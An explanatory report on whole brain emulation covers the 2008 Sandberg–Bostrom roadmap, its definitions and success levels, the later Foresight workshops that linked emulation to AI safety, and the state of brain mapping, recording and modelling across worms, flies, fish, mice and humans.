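# Whole brain emulation roadmaps and the case for linking brain mapping to AI safety

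## What whole brain emulation is and what would count as success

Whole brain emulation, better known as mind uploading, is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in great detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a computer so that it behaves essentially as the original did. Nobody has managed this yet, even for a worm with 302 neurons. The idea's standard technical form and most of the field's vocabulary come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007.

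Since about 2023, some researchers have linked emulation to the risks of advanced AI, using three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though forecasters draw the line in different places. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. All three terms appear in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting to which the organisers invited thirty researchers. They argue that software minds copied from human brains would be aligned simply because they came from humans, so speeding up emulation might lower the risk from unaligned AGI. The strength of this argument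 depends largely on the kind of emulation, and people use the word for very different things.

### From a brain to a running program

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when enough arrive, fires a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre called an axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next. A synapse can make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire, and synapses differ in strength. Their strengths change with use, which neuroscientists generally think is how brains store memories. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and connectomics is the work of making such maps. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At 100 bits per synapse, a human wiring map would take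 up roughly two petabytes by the memo's estimate, and the settings of the individual neurons would add less than one per cent.

Turning brain tissue into a program takes three steps: scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians chemically preserve it after death, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The plan is for software to then interpret the images by cleaning them up, tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating the numbers a model needs, such as the strength of each synapse. Finally, a computer runs equations for all of these parts together, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

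*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work a little differently, putting recordings from living brains first because a wiring map alone does not reveal how fast neurons fire or how their synapses behave. Sandberg and Bostrom had left open whether researchers could infer function from a scan. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still class the question as unsolved.

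Sandberg and Bostrom propose that a complete database of the brain's low-level parts, and the local rules for how they interact, would be enough to emulate it. Intelligence would then emerge from the parts even if the experimenters didn't understand how a brain thinks. They add that somebody would still have to know enough neuroscience to decide which data matter and to notice when the model is wrong.

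### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though the words are interchangeable in ordinary speech. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) compares the distinction to weather forecasting. One forecaster might fit a statistical formula to recent temperatures and rainfall, while another models the currents of the atmosphere. They may predict tomorrow's weather equally well, but only the second model contains anything that corresponds to wind. Linssen and Koene expect models of that kind to hold up better in conditions they weren't tuned for.

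A footnote in the roadmap makes the distinction exact. Take a system S with a state x, which for a brain means everything relevant about its neurons and synapses at one moment. The dynamics f give the next state from the present state and the inputs I, and a function g gives the output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system T has a state X, dynamics F and an output function G of its own:

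X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), O(t) = G(X(t))

T simulates S if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same series of inputs, it produces the same output within some tolerance. (The footnote describes this condition as matching outputs, but its inequality, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, limits the gap between states.) T emulates S if, in addition, F = f up to a bijective transformation of X, which is a relabelling that pairs each state of one system with exactly one state of the other. A programmer can therefore store a neuron's voltage in any format that preserves which state leads to which. The condition also excludes models with the wrong inner workings whose output function G happens to produce the right outputs.

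For example, the state of a vending machine that releases a can at every third coin is the number of coins inserted since the last can. A program that keeps this count in binary emulates the machine. Replaying a recording of yesterday's sales does not, because the recording matches the machine's behavior only for yesterday's coins.

The strict version of the definition doesn't work for brains. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with minutely different starting states drift apart until their outputs no longer match. Since no scan is perfect, nobody could even simulate a brain by the strict standard, let alone emulate one. But brains are noisy anyway, and people still think coherently, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard. The model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that its behavior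 is practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

An emulation of a person would therefore not necessarily predict what that person does. If both received the same job offer on the same morning, one might accept and the other decline, and this would not count against the emulation as long as both answers were in character. This looser standard is harder to apply, because someone has to establish which choices are in character, and the person has only one life to compare against.

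Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction, but require an emulation to reproduce the internal causes only at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Because a modeller could otherwise choose a very crude level and claim success, they define a "minimal brain emulation" with required properties such as accurate wiring, a variety of cell types and the capacity for change. A model that meets these requirements may still differ greatly from the original brain, since they measure faithfulness separately. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the original's neurons.

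### The success levels

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine criteria of success, numbered 1a to 6c.

| Success level | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions | A catalogue of neuron and synapse types and how each behaves |
| 1b Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D image of an entire brain | A stack of microscope images covering a whole fish larva's brain |
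| 2 Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with a model counterpart for every object | A worm's wiring map with the electrical properties of each cell filled in |
| 3 Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species | A model mouse brain that passes between slow-wave sleep and waking |
| 4 Species-generic emulation | The full range of the species' behaviour and learning | A model mouse that learns mazes as mice do, but resembles no particular mouse |
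| 5 Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's, with most memories and skills intact | A model dog that its owner recognises |
| 6a Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a human job | A model colleague whom co-workers cannot tell from the original |
| 6b Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's | An emulation that feels pain as the original would |
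| 6c Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person | An emulation whose future the original has selfish reasons to care about |

Levels 1a, 1b and 2 are milestones on the way to an emulation, not emulations themselves. The roadmap sets the sixth group aside because its criteria are poorly understood and hard to turn into tests, and it is not obvious how they relate to levels 4 and 5. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) makes the choice of criterion depend on the purpose. He is interested in medical prostheses that could replace part or all of a brain, so he wants evidence that the patient's sense of self survives as well as their abilities, which is a criterion from the sixth group. For testing drugs, level 3 or 4 would presumably be enough.

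One way to check for level 5 is to measure what Linssen and Koene call "fidelity", which is how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the original person. They propose a large battery of tests. Some would compare statistics of neural firing. Others would be ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning or language, plus questions about particular events in the person's life. The emulation's profile should match the original's, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also be dyslexic. But researchers haven't agreed on a battery or on pass marks, and Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient. They add that losing one's body and waking up as software would probably change anybody's personality and desires, so some mismatch might reflect the experience rather than a fault in the copy. They suggest running the first tests immediately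 after the upload.

### How much biological detail a model needs

The roadmap rates a model's biological detail separately from its performance, on a scale adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. The scale runs from 1 (coarsest) to 11 (finest). Level 1 represents a brain as a set of program modules, as in classic AI. Level 2 represents brain regions and the links between them, level 3 represents populations of neurons with averaged activity, and level 4 represents spiking neurons with changing synaptic states. Level 5 adds electrophysiology, which includes voltages, currents and the various ion channels (the pores through which charged atoms cross a cell's membrane). Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals across synapses) and other small molecules. The remaining levels add proteins and gene expression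 (7), the states of protein complexes (8), their positions in the cell (9), single molecules (10) and quantum interactions (11).

Fine-grained models rest on fairly well-understood physics but need enormous computing power. Coarse models need little computing power, but building one requires working out what a region of the brain computes.

An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus on detail levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be needed at first, until experience showed what modellers could safely leave out. To scan a brain for levels 4 to 6, microscopes have to resolve features of around 5 nanometres, because the thinnest axons, and the necks of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit, can be 50 nanometres across or less. The participants settled on volume elements of 5×5×50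 nanometres, which means about 10²¹ elements for a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres.

People still quote these figures, but they deserve some caution. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen workshop participants by name in the roadmap, and they say that deeper levels may turn out to be necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the required detail as an open empirical question, and they list hormones and the non-neuronal cells called glia among the things an emulation might also need. High resolution is also not enough on its own, because detail levels 5 and 6 are largely about chemistry, and electron microscopes show hardly any chemistry even though they show shape very well.

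### Scale separation

The poll rests on the assumption that modellers can leave out the finer levels. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail, the brain's behaviour no longer depends on the finer details. Many physical systems work like this. Atoms in a laser interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can predict how the laser's modes (its large-scale patterns of light) grow and decay from equations that include only the modes. Logic operations in a computer depend on electric currents, but a programmer can emulate an old machine bit by bit without modelling the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small and large eddies keep affecting each other, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow in detail without also computing the small-scale flow.

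Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles. One plausible cut-off is the synapse, where a simple rule for its effect on signals might stand in for all its chemistry. Another lies between individual molecules and their concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that whole minicolumns (small column-shaped groups of cells in the cortex) could replace neurons as the basic unit. They cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could influence a sensory decision. That result is compatible with scale separation, but it suggests that any cut-off lies no higher than the single neuron.

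Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off. Influences from below the model's level of detail would keep affecting the real brain, and nothing in the model would correspond to them, so F could not equal f in the footnote's notation. The only remedy would be to model everything down to the particles. Sandberg and Bostrom think this would plausibly work in principle, but it may always require more computing power than is available. Simulations of particular phenomena would still be possible and useful.

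Researchers can test the assumption of scale separation piecemeal, by emulating one circuit or region at several levels of detail and seeing at which level the emulation stops matching the tissue. In January 2025, Koene still listed scale separation among the assumptions behind whole brain emulation.

### Frozen emulations and emulations that learn

Engineers usually train an artificial neural network first, then run it with its connection strengths fixed. Brains learn while they run. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over seconds and more lastingly over minutes to hours, and synapses form and disappear over days to weeks. The update rules describe how neurons and synapses change with experience over the longer spans. A frozen emulation omits these rules, so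 it can respond but cannot learn or form new memories. The memo estimates that its behaviour might stay plausible for seconds or minutes.

Whether a frozen model counts as an emulation depends on the time period. Over a second or two, the connection strengths hardly change, so a modeller can treat them as constants and F may come very close to f. Over a day, the connection strengths are part of the state x and their changes are part of f, so a model that omits those changes doesn't meet the definition. A frozen model could not do a job that required remembering instructions from earlier that day, and it can reach level 3 at most, because level 4 requires the full learning capacity of the species.

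The update rules are also the part neuroscientists understand least. Observing them directly would require following the same synapses in an intact brain for days, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue they image. The memo's guess about the effect of slightly wrong rules draws on pharmacology. Antidepressants alter emotional processing and sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, whereas patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with faulty update rules might therefore be coherent and recognisable, yet diverge from the original much as a person changes on long-term medication. This is an argument by analogy that no one can currently test.

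### Three borderline cases

In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley published a model that used the wiring of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, and the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is the kind of model that counts as an emulation, because its outputs arise from connections taken from a real brain. It also passes the 90% test for "whole brain". But its connection strengths are fixed, most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and it cannot fly, court or learn. It is a frozen emulation at best, and its results so far are closer to a partial emulation of feeding and grooming than to success level 3.

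A chatbot trained on one person's writings would not count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may capture the author's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Part of the problem is that a diary contains too little information. A diary of a million words takes up about six megabytes, several hundred million times less than the two petabytes estimated for a human wiring map. Not every synapse matters to who someone is, but the gap is so large that a vast number of different brains could have written the same diary.

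A better chatbot, trained on decades of messages and video, might fool the person's friends. It would then pass the outward test that the roadmap attaches to level 6a while completely failing the definition of emulation, so conversation alone cannot show whether something is an emulation. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in his essay that language models are not brain simulators, but in the Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, he says that in a sense they are. The second usage fits the 2008 definition better, but a chatbot is not an emulation under either. A low-fidelity emulation falls between the diary model and a full scan. It is a model fitted to an individual's brain recordings and behaviour without a complete map of the wiring. Whether it counts as an emulation depends on how much of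 the brain's internal causation the fitting recovers.

The hardest case is a human brain model that doesn't represent any particular person. A team at Fudan University has simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. Because its wiring is guessed, the model isn't an emulation by anyone's definition. But a later team might build a generic model properly, by pooling excellent data from many brains. Schons expects the first human models to be of this kind, without any individual's memories or personality.

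The roadmap is not consistent on this point. It describes success level 4 as a "species generic" emulation. Yet in their list of milestones, Sandberg and Bostrom deny that a model built from general data about a species would be a true emulation, because it copies no individual. One can reconcile the two passages by reading level 4 as a description of how well an emulation performs: a team scans one particular mouse, and the result behaves like a mouse but has lost whatever made that mouse distinctive. A model pooled from many brains has no single original, so there is no f for its F to equal, and level 5 could not apply to it. It might still learn, talk and work as people do, which would make it a remarkable simulation of a human being.

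## What the roadmaps are for and how their purpose has changed

A technology roadmap usually starts from a product that already works. The semiconductor industry's 2007 roadmap, which Sandberg and Bostrom cite in their computing forecasts, gave fairly confident projections to 2016 and listed the research problems engineers would have to solve for chips to keep improving until 2022. Whole brain emulation has no working product to improve, and it may be impossible. A roadmap for it has to state what must be true for the idea to work, identify the missing capabilities, and suggest experiments that would show early if the idea is wrong.

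### Falsifiable design

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that technologies which exist only in theory attract speculation and untestable claims. To counter this, they adopt "falsifiable design", which the computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed in 2007. It requires designers to list every assumption and claim that no laboratory has yet tested, map the uncertainties and edge cases, and design a series of experiments that would gradually reduce them. Szabo thinks nobody should base an important decision on a proposal that lacks these parts, except in the most predictable areas of technology.

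For example, the plan to build an emulation from microscope images assumes that the images contain enough information to work out how each neuron and synapse behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing this on nervous tissue whose function is already known. Researchers would image the tissue with an electron microscope and try various ways of deducing its function from the images. If none worked, the scanners would have to capture more than shape, or researchers would have to invent a new kind of scanner.

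Some of the assumptions are harder to test. One is that a computer can calculate brain activity, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that continual failure to emulate brains, with no other good explanation, would be some evidence against this. The evidence would be weak, because a failing team could always blame its scanner or models, and the roadmap sets no date by which anyone should have succeeded.

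The edge cases are biological complications that a simple model might miss. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated informally how likely each was to matter and how much trouble it would cause. They rated all the complications that would cause profound trouble, such as quantum computation inside neurons, "very unlikely", and the only ones they rated "very likely", such as undiscovered ion channels, were minor nuisances. Other researchers have disputed parts of this assessment. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom thought it merely possible that an emulation would need the brain's glial cells, and expected only minor problems if it did. But at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet argued that the lack of computational models of glia is a real obstacle to simulating a brain.

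A forecast can list its assumptions clearly and still be inaccurate. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who later attended the Oxford workshop, wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom call the first careful analysis of brain emulation. They cite it as a good example of falsifiable design. Merkle predicted that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". By 2025 the largest piece of human brain mapped at synaptic resolution was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 report's companion website.

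### The 2008 route to a human emulation

The 2007 workshop brought together specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. Sandberg and Bostrom had circulated a white paper among the participants, and they turned it into the roadmap using the participants' additions. Sandberg and Bostrom call the roadmap a first draft, and they answer the charge that it was premature by arguing that weak methods of looking ahead are better than none when the stakes may be extremely high.

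Besides scanning, interpretation and simulation, Sandberg and Bostrom call for three supporting kinds of work: much fuller knowledge of the brain's low-level parts, neuroscience on an industrial scale, and systematic validation. Validation means checking that each step produces accurate data before the next step relies on them. In 2008 neuroscientists mostly did this by replicating each other's results or investigating unexpected ones. One alternative is to generate virtual brain tissue whose wiring is known exactly, cut it into virtual slices, and see whether the reconstruction software recovers the right network.

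Sandberg and Bostrom found no single technology that had to be ready before the others could advance. Better microscopes and better image-processing software, for instance, each make the other more useful. But slow progress in one area can reduce the demand and funding for the rest.

For a funder, the most practical part of the roadmap is probably its account of who would pay for each technology even if nobody wanted to emulate a brain. Demand from consumers, gamers and industry drives improvements in computers. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend mainly on research funding. But hardly anyone outside the field needs to handle huge numbers of brain-tissue blocks, scan entire brains at high resolution, or automatically infer what neurons do from images. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that these neglected tasks need the most support. They are also the hardest to forecast, since so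 few people work on them.

The route has two phases. In the first, researchers develop the basic methods on partial scans and small models, and find out whether emulation is feasible and how much detail it needs. The second begins once they have an automated pipeline from tissue to running model. The main problem is then scale, and they can move to increasingly complex brains.

| Milestone in the 2008 roadmap | What it involves |
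|---|---|
| Ground-truth models | Test cases with known biology, against which researchers can check scans, interpretations and simulations |
| Appropriate level | Finding out whether brains have a suitable scale separation, and at what level of detail |
| Full cell simulation | A complete model of one cell, as a rehearsal for larger simulations |
| Body simulation | A virtual body and surroundings, ideally good enough to fool a real animal connected to them |
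| Simulation hardware | Specialised computers, if they prove necessary or more effective |
| Organism simulation | A whole animal's nervous system, body and surroundings, modelled on general data about its species |
| Deducing function | A demonstration that scans reveal every relevant functional property at some level of detail |
| Complete inventory | A database of a nervous system that includes the electrical properties of its cells and synapses |
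| Automated pipeline | A system that turns a tissue sample into a model without major human intervention |
| Partial emulation | One neural system, such as a retina, copied from a particular brain |
| Eutelic organism emulation | A worm or other animal whose species has a fixed nervous system |
| Invertebrate emulation | A snail or insect that can learn |
| Small mammal emulation | A mouse or rat |
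| Large mammal emulation | A higher mammal, for evidence about individuality, memory, skills and safety |
| Human emulation | An interactive emulation of a human brain |

The order of the milestones isn't strict. Sandberg and Bostrom say that the full cell simulation is not really necessary, and that researchers might skip the worm and start with a more complex invertebrate. The invertebrate milestone has the clearest test. If an experimenter trains a snail before scanning it, the emulated snail should still show the trained response, which a model built from general knowledge of snails would not be expected to show.

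The choice of animal is one of the main uncertainties in the roadmap. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, yet in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of its neurons' electrical behaviour, probably because the cells are so small. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore thought snails and fruit flies might be better subjects. Within the vertebrate brain, they favoured the retina, which is accessible, well studied and not too complex.

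It is also uncertain how scientists would organise the work. In ordinary computational biology, they use experiments to build a model, then use the model to choose further experiments. Emulation would add enormous scans at the start of this cycle and, at the end, simulations that have to behave like the tissue, whereas an ordinary model need only test a hypothesis. People from very different disciplines would have to agree on how to share data and what counts as a result, which they still haven't done. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of three challenges for the whole field. The other two, how much detail an emulation needs and how to infer function from structure, were already on the 2008 list.

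Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 judgement about what would limit emulation has held up less well. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, and they expected large-scale work to be limited mainly by raw computing power and money for scanning facilities. For mammal-sized brains, Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the connections between processors to be the main hardware constraints, and they consider the shortage of suitable biological data more fundamental than either.

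### The reasons given in 2008

In their introduction, Sandberg and Bostrom give four reasons to study emulation. The first is research, since they see emulation as the natural end point of computational neuroscience and a test bed for experiments. The second is economic, because copies of skilled workers could transform an economy so much that even a small chance of it deserves investigation. The third is individual survival through back-up copies, or "digital immortality". The fourth is philosophical, since a working emulation would test theories of mind and identity and might also be a radical new form of human enhancement.

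The workshop deliberately avoided ethics, social effects and the philosophy of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom thought those discussions would go better once people understood the brain more completely, and expected future workshops to include them.

The roadmap discusses AI mainly as a competitor to emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend emulation partly because it has a well-defined goal, whereas in 2008 nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. They mention a risk that AI might arrive first and remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating brains. They also expect the two fields to help each other. Powerful AI could speed up neuroscience, and a good model of the cortex's circuits and learning rules might give AI researchers a general learning system. Sandberg and Bostrom present this last possibility as a benefit, but by 2023 some people who wanted emulation for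 the sake of AI safety saw it as one of the main dangers.

The roadmap does warn that human emulation could arrive suddenly, depending on which capability matures last. If it is computing power, people will see emulations of increasingly complex animals and have time to prepare for a human one. If it is high-resolution scanning, image interpretation or neural modelling, plenty of computing power will already be available, and a fairly small project might move quickly from simple brains to human ones, leaving society little time to think about it.

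### AI safety becomes the main reason

The workshop on ethics and strategy took place sixteen years later, in May 2023, when Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, who runs Foresight Institute, chaired a meeting near Oxford. Participants were to review the technology, outline ways to reach a full emulation, judge whether anyone could speed this up, and work out the strategic, ethical and risk questions. The organisers knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the field since 2008, and in the Foresight Institute report they say they wanted a new one because AI was accelerating.

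In their account, earlier discussions generally assumed that emulation was a long way off, while guesses about when AGI would arrive ranged widely. Some people also worried that the neuroscience behind emulation would make AGI more capable without making it safer. Then many people moved their AGI forecasts earlier, and some of them began to ask whether a deliberate push could bring emulation forward too. So the purpose changed mainly because views of AI changed, and much less because of any breakthrough in emulation. In the talks, David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, based his plans on AGI arriving in about ten years, and the alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart had cut her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five. Sandberg asked in his title whether the pairing of the two fields was a match made in heaven, a race between tortoise and hare, or "Too Little, Too Late?"

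Foresight Institute states three conditions for the strategy. AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the acceleration must not create other risks or ethical problems. Stating these conditions is useful, but they are much harder to test than the assumptions of 2008. No laboratory can measure how far away AGI is, and the organisers don't say how many years would be too few or how much acceleration would be enough. Participants in an informal survey gave varied odds for AGI within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, though they tended to find short timelines plausible. The report's closing notes include considerations on both sides of the third condition.

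The meeting's projects had changed less since the 2008 roadmap than its purpose had. Participants voted for a survey of imaging methods as the first priority and a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons, then check that the emulation had kept a memory, as the second. Either would have fitted into the 2008 roadmap unchanged. Only the third-placed project, on brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it) for AI safety, clearly belonged to the new agenda. Another group proposed a model of the brain that includes its non-neuronal cells and expected it to take fifty years, which is hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's ten.

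The following year the meeting moved to Berkeley, grew to more than sixty people and took a longer name. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, sorts the meeting's ideas into four pathways. The first is "hi-fi" emulation, the original plan of copying a brain in biological detail. The second is "lo-fi" emulation, a low-fidelity version made from partial data. The third uses brain-computer interfaces to make people better at working with AI, and the fourth builds human social traits such as empathy into designed AI. One working group went beyond these pathways and discussed editing the genes of embryos to produce more intelligent people.

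The 2008 roadmap dealt with one technology, whole brain emulation, and gave various reasons for wanting it. By 2024 the goal was AI safety, and emulation had become one of several technologies that might help. Participants hadn't necessarily found the alternatives more promising. Rao describes brain-computer interfaces as an expensive, slow and high-risk route to alignment, and Jan Kirchner of OpenAI warned at the meeting that AI might still endanger people even if their brains were directly connected to it. The participants compared all the pathways by benefit, risk, cost and time, but Rao calls the estimates ballpark figures and says that not everyone agreed with them.

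The 2024 report also reads more like a call to action. Szabo asks designers to state what could prove them wrong, while Rao urges leaders to ask how AGI will serve humanity's interests instead of whether it will. People who come to a workshop on "Safe AI" through neurotechnology are a self-selected group, so their interest in these pathways is weak evidence of what neuroscientists or AI researchers in general believe. Sandberg advised the meeting to treat critics as an "unpaid focus group". He proposed answering them with clearer metrics and benchmarks, and workshops on the ethics and consequences of emulation.

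### The 2025 report puts neuroscience first again

Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report for researchers, funders and technical professionals, and hope to recruit some of them. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. Their report starts from the work of recording living brains, mapping their wiring and modelling them, whereas Foresight Institute's reports start from AGI. They examine each kind of work in the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human.

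Zanichelli and colleagues list scientific insight as the first reason for emulating a brain, since a faithful model could show how perception, memory and decisions arise from neural circuits. Their second reason is that clinicians could test treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders faster and more cheaply. AI comes third, in a single sentence saying that some people anticipate AI systems with a brain-like architecture, which might be easier to align with human values. They don't argue for or against this idea. Much like the 2007 workshop, they leave out ethics, social effects, consciousness and the preservation of personality.

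The 2025 report involved some of the same people as the earlier efforts. Zanichelli spoke at the 2023 workshop, and Rao lists him and two of his co-authors, Isaak Freeman and Philip Shiu, among the people at the 2024 one. Sandberg appears among the contributors on the report's website. The intended audience probably explains part of the difference. Foresight Institute records that participants in 2023 complained that most neuroscientists regard emulation as science fiction, and opening with AGI could put off the neuroscientists the report is meant to win over. There may also be some real doubt. Schons, who led the report, says that AI risk first drew him to the subject, and that he is now less certain of the link between the two.

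Zanichelli and colleagues recommend pursuing two lines of work in parallel next. One is to collect recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which biological details an emulation needs. The other is to prepare for emulating mammals by developing cheaper mapping, better ways to infer function and more suitable computers. This plan is close to the first phase of the 2008 roadmap, but puts much more weight on recording the animal while it is alive. They also think academic laboratories will need help from start-ups and from focused research organisations, which are non-profit teams set up to build a particular tool or dataset. Shiu declares a shareholding in the company Eon Systems.

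The definition of the goal is still changing. The report sets the threshold for a "whole brain" at 90% of the neurons, but the same authors' website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The website's summary of a minimal emulation also leaves out the capacity for change, so an emulation that cannot change might qualify.

### The unfinished update

The participants in 2023 broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed a successor. They sketched out its goals, audience and chapters, and Foresight Institute planned to publish it at the 2024 workshop. At that workshop, the roadmap was still a project for a working group, whose members included Sandberg and Randall Koene of the Carboncopies foundation. According to Rao, the group wanted a two-person team to take charge to make sure the roadmap was finished, and estimated that finishing it would take a few months.

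Their outline had an introduction and chapters on success criteria, validation, the main approaches and timelines. They planned to put the applications to AI safety in an appendix, although they stressed that emulations might be "aligned by default". They also worried that, because the field is young, their roadmap could steer money and talent towards today's favourite methods and close off better ones, so they proposed to keep scrutinising and updating it.

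Foresight Institute had broadened its own framing by then. *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2025), which announces a meeting in San Francisco, begins with life-saving medicine, insights into consciousness and human flourishing. The organisers then turn to AGI and call neurotechnology a possible defence against it. They suggest that neurotechnology could help people collaborate or compete with AI systems, or show engineers how to build a more human-like AGI. They don't spell out the 2023 idea of software minds that are aligned because they came from human brains.

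Carboncopies now hosts a group that is revising and extending the 2008 roadmap, apparently as a continuation of the same effort. The group plans to hold workshops, invite public comment on drafts of individual sections, and publish some sections in peer-reviewed journals. On its welcome page, it describes the goal as a digital replica of a brain, including its consciousness, memories and personality. This is closer to the 2008 aim of individual survival than to anything about AI. The page's lists of drafts and published sections were both empty on 30 June 2026, two years after the working group's estimate of a few months.

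## How far brain mapping and brain models have come

Whole brain emulation requires mapping the brain's wiring, recording living brains and building models, and mapping has come furthest. Mapping uses dead tissue, which a laboratory can spend years imaging, and the main obstacles to mapping a bigger brain are labour and money. Recording has to happen while the animal is alive, and physics limits how deep and how fast a microscope can image. Models need both kinds of data, and both are in short supply. The table shows the state of the field in autumn 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues finished their survey.

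| Animal | Neurons | Largest recording of single cells | Wiring map | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About 150 at once | Complete, for about ten individuals | 136 neurons in a simulated body that crawls |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80,000, once a second | Whole brain imaged and traced, proofreading unfinished | Single circuits, such as one for eye movements |
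| Adult fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 in the brain | Upper third of the brain, 8–12 times a second | Complete | Nearly the whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a million, twice a second | One cubic millimetre (0.2%), mostly not proofread | A patch of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 at once | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons proofread | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

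### Recording living brains

Most large recordings rely on calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers give an animal a gene for a protein that glows in response to calcium, then film the glow through a microscope. This works for most of a zebrafish larva's brain because the larva is almost transparent. However, at one image a second, filming is about 100 times too slow for the fish's fastest neurons, so it shows which cells were active but not exactly when they fired.

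Electrodes record individual spikes, but only from the hundreds or few thousands of neurons near the probes. A newer method, voltage imaging, uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage. One team has used it to film 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons at over 200 images a second. That is about the speed researchers would want for emulation, but the data come from a single fish. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once. Even recordings from the worm fall well short of that, partly because a crawling worm bends its whole nervous system, which makes individual cells hard to track.

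Larger and less transparent brains are even harder to record. Air-filled tubes run through a fly's brain and scatter light. One team surgically removed them and imaged a whole fly brain 28 times a second, but the depth resolution was only about 10 micrometres, coarser than the width of most neurons there, which is 2 to 6 micrometres. In mice, scattering limits single-cell imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain, so the largest recording, of a million neurons, covers a little over 1% of the brain. Optical methods in people would require genetically altering the patient's neurons, so researchers use electrodes instead, often during brain surgery. One such study recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes.

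Zanichelli and colleagues expect that no one will ever be able to record the activity of every individual neuron in a human brain. Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

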